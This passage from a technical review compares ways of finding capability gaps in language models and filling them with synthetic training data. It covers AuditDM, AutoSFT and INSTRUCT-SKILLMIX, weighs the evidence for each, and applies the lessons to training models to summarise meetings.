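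LESS may also work worse for summaries than for these tests, where most answers are short. It averages the gradient over a whole answer, and Xia and colleagues warn that this average becomes less informative as answers get longer. It also scores each example separately, whereas Siboni and Rostami mapped transfer between tasks by training models on mixtures.

### Searching for new failures

EvalTree can only sort questions that a benchmark already contains. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, trained a model to write new ones. Their system, AuditDM, looks for failures in multimodal models that answer questions about images.

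The auditor is a copy of Gemma3-4B, a small Google model. Given an image, the auditor can write a question about it, an instruction for editing it, or a caption that an image generator uses to make a new version. The target model and a group of other models then answer a question about the result. Reinforcement learning rewards the auditor when the target's answer differs in meaning from the one the group agrees on. Liu and colleagues assume that if the other models agree, the question is probably answerable and their shared answer is probably correct.

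After this training, 91.1% of the auditor's 20,000 attempts exposed an error in PaliGemma2-3B, compared with 21.4% without it. On difficult images, the larger PaliGemma2-28B was worse than the 3-billion-parameter version at counting and recognising colours, and more likely to describe things that weren't there. Average benchmark scores, on which the larger model usually leads, don't show these weaknesses.

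Some of the apparent failures were faults in the questions. The researchers checked 1,000 disagreements by hand and found that 81.3% were real errors by the target. In another 11.5%, both answers were acceptable, and in the other 7.2%, the image didn't contain the answer. Training the model on all of these disagreements would teach it to answer some questions whose answers aren't in the image.

Training on the auditor's examples raised Gemma3-4B's score on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, from 67.6 to 75.0. Scores rose on all eight general benchmarks, though on one by only 0.4 points. Training on the same images with ordinary questions raised the MMBench score only to 69.6. This difference suggests that the auditor's questions and altered images helped, but some of the gain may come from the answers, which relied on agreement among other models, some of them larger.

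For a similar auditor of summaries, disagreement between models would be weaker evidence of an error than it is for a question like "How many cups are on the table?", because two good summaries of a meeting can include different facts. The auditor could instead ask the models about particular decisions in the transcript, but that would not test whether they can choose what to include in a summary.

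### Counting examples before writing more

A model may fail at a task even though its training data contain plenty of examples, so a developer should check the data before adding more. In *AutoSFT*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave this work to a team of AI agents. The agents tried to improve the data used to tune Qwen3-1.7B, a small base model, for IFEval and IFBench, two tests of whether a model follows checkable constraints.

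A single agent working alone completed 33 rounds of training and changed only the share of each category. It never edited an example or wrote a new one, and its best result came in round 9. He and colleagues therefore divided the work. One agent chooses the training data for each round, and another runs the training and tests. Four more agents look for problems in the data, the failed answers, the training loss and the results of earlier rounds. The last one writes new examples, in four steps:

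1. It reads the test results and picks constraints, or combinations of constraints, that the model handles badly.
2. It counts the examples in the pool that already satisfy each one, treating about 1,000 as enough.
3. If there are far fewer, it has a language model write new examples. In round 9, its targets had between 4 and 161 examples each.
4. It keeps only examples that pass a program's check of the constraint, a separate review of their meaning and a search for text copied from the tests.

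Adding the agent that writes examples raised the best IFEval score from 78.2 to 81.6 and the best IFBench score from 49.0 to 52.0. The clearest improvement was in repeating the user's request word for word before answering. The model did this correctly about 40% of the time for eight rounds, then 75.6% in the round that added new examples. It also scored higher on counting words and sentences and on avoiding commas than in the run without the agent. Each of these skills had dozens of test questions.

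The score on one constraint, which involves odd and even numbers of syllables, stayed at zero after three batches of new examples. He and colleagues suspect that a model this small can't learn it from examples alone. The model also scored lower on a few other skills with synthesis than without it. The researchers don't discuss these skills individually, and most had only a handful of test questions. With nine questions, getting one more wrong lowers the score by 11 points. For some of the combinations the agent chose, the benchmark had at most one question, too few to tell whether the model had learned them from the new examples.

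The overall gains also need some caution, because the researchers ran only one search with the synthesis agent and one without it. In the earlier single-agent run, the agent accidentally trained on the same data twice, and the two IFBench scores differed by 2.5 points, nearly as much as the 2.9-point gain from synthesis. The IFEval gain is more convincing, because every round with synthesis from the ninth onward beat the best of 31 rounds without it.

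Another of their experiments shows that the number of examples can be a misleading measure of how well a skill is covered. In a run without synthesis or the analysis agents, the agent nearly doubled the examples of repeating a request, from 500 to 974, all built from the same template. Accuracy on that skill rose only from 23.8% to 25.0%. In a run with the analysis agents, one of them found that 792 such examples shared a template. The system replaced some of the data with 2,752 examples that varied the wording and order of the instruction, and accuracy rose from 39.0% to 73.8%. This change added examples as well as variety, but the first run suggests that adding examples alone would have improved accuracy little. A developer with thousands of summaries that all answer "Summarise this article" may have the same problem.

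### Starting from a list of skills

AutoSFT's agents used a benchmark to decide which skills to look for. A developer can also ask a language model to list the skills an assistant needs, then generate examples of each. Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024), in *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX*, did this in three steps:

1. GPT-4-Turbo listed topics that people ask about, the skills each topic requires and common types of request, such as asking for information.
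2. A program drew two skills and a type of request at random.
3. GPT-4-Turbo wrote a request that needed both skills, and a good response to it.

A list of 500 skills gives almost 125,000 possible pairs, so the program rarely draws the same one twice. Producing 4,000 examples cost less than $600. After training on them, the base version of Llama 3 8B won 42.8% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges pairs of answers and the score corrects for their length. Meta's instruction-tuned version won 22.9%.

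Kaur and colleagues also used Mistral 7B to test which part of the method mattered. The table includes only versions trained on 1,000 examples with responses written by GPT-4-Turbo.

| Source of the requests | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Alpaca, longest responses | 19.6% |
| Alpaca, random | 23.5% |
| UltraChat, random | 25.6% |
| ShareGPT (conversations users posted online), random | 26.0% |
| One skill per request, taken from Alpaca and UltraChat | 27.0% |
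| Two skills per request, taken from Alpaca and UltraChat | 27.5% |
| One skill per request, listed by GPT-4-Turbo | 38.3% |
| Two skills per request, listed by GPT-4-Turbo | 38.3% |

Combining skills made almost no difference. The paper credits most of the improvement to extracting skills, but its main comparison is with Alpaca data whose responses came from an older GPT-4, and a model trained on those responses had a win rate of only about 10%. When the same model wrote the responses, data built from skills in existing datasets scored about 4 to 8 points higher than the Alpaca requests and less than 2 points higher than the other two sets. Having GPT-4-Turbo list the skills produced the large gain of about 11 points.

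One possible reason is that a skill list taken from a dataset has the dataset's gaps. A model's own list avoids those gaps but can have others, and the method has no step for finding them.

In InstructLab, an open-source project begun by IBM and Red Hat, human contributors maintain a taxonomy of skills and knowledge. They write a few examples for a branch, and a language model generates more like them. An empty branch for meeting summaries would be easy to see, and someone who knows what a good summary looks like could write the first examples. But a taxonomy contains only what its contributors thought to add, and it takes more human work than a list generated for a few dollars. Kaur and colleagues didn't compare their method with InstructLab, so their results don't show which produces better data.

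### Gaps the tests don't cover

Kaur and colleagues' Llama 3 model also shows that a high score can hide a weakness. It won nearly twice as many AlpacaEval comparisons as Meta's tuned version, but solved only 51.1% of GSM8K's school math problems, compared with 76.1% for Meta's. The base model had solved 50.0%, so the new data barely improved its math. The researchers warn that their "results look stronger on paper than they actually are", and note that their benchmarks don't test multi-page answers.

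A benchmark's filters can remove a task before anyone looks for weaknesses. For one of their trees, Zeng and colleagues took 10,000 requests from WildChat, kept only the first exchange of each conversation, and dropped exchanges longer than 4,096 tokens. The tree therefore can't show that a model is bad at summarising long reports or at shortening a summary when the user asks for that later in the conversation. SmolLM2's main evaluation had no summarisation benchmark, so this kind of analysis could not have found problems with its summaries.

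AuditDM doesn't use a fixed set of questions, but it depends on other models to recognise a mistake. If the target and all the others misread a clock in the same way, their answers match, and the auditor gets no reward for finding the error. The method is therefore better at finding where one model does worse than the rest than at finding weaknesses they share.

Tests can also reveal a weakness that developers shouldn't fix. Zeng and colleagues built a tree for Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On one branch about ethical and sensitive communication, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B. Many requests on that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. A developer who automatically generated data for every weak branch would have trained the model to comply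 with toxic requests.

### Gaps and habits in synthetic data

Synthetic examples can only be as good as the model that makes them. The image generator in AuditDM was bad at drawing diagrams, and adding its images lowered PaliGemma2-3B's scores on AI2D, a test of understanding diagrams. Leaving those images out and writing new questions about the original diagrams raised the score from 74.7 to 78.2.

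The choice of generator also matters for text. When Kaur and colleagues repeated their method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of GPT-4-Turbo, Mistral 7B's win rate fell from about 38% to 25.5%. The judge was a GPT-4 model and might favour GPT-4-Turbo's style, but Claude 3 Opus mostly ranked models in the same order in a separate check. The researchers describe their synthetic data as impressive but "robotic", and less varied than people's writing.

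One experiment replaced 20% of the responses in a 2,000-example set with one-paragraph answers to imitate the uneven work of human contributors. The average length of the trained model's responses fell from 2,817 to 1,746 characters, and its win rate fell from 31.6% to 23.9%. Replacing the same share with deliberately careless answers reduced the win rate to less than 1%. Careless answers did less damage when GPT-4-Turbo had listed the skills itself, lowering the win rate from 36.2% to 24.6%.

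These results matter for anyone adding summaries to the training data, since most summaries are short. Summaries may do less harm than the one-paragraph answers did, because a request for a summary signals that the answer should be short. Developers should still check whether answers to other requests have become shorter.

It is also harder to filter out bad synthetic summaries than bad examples of the skills AutoSFT targeted. A program can check whether a response contains a comma, but not whether a summary of a meeting reports the right decision. If the generator often attributes decisions to the wrong person, the new summaries will contain that mistake, and a language model used to review them may miss it too. If the generator also writes the transcripts, they may lack the interruptions and changes of mind that make real meetings hard to summarise. Using real transcripts, where privacy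 allows, and having people check a sample of the summaries against them would reduce both problems.
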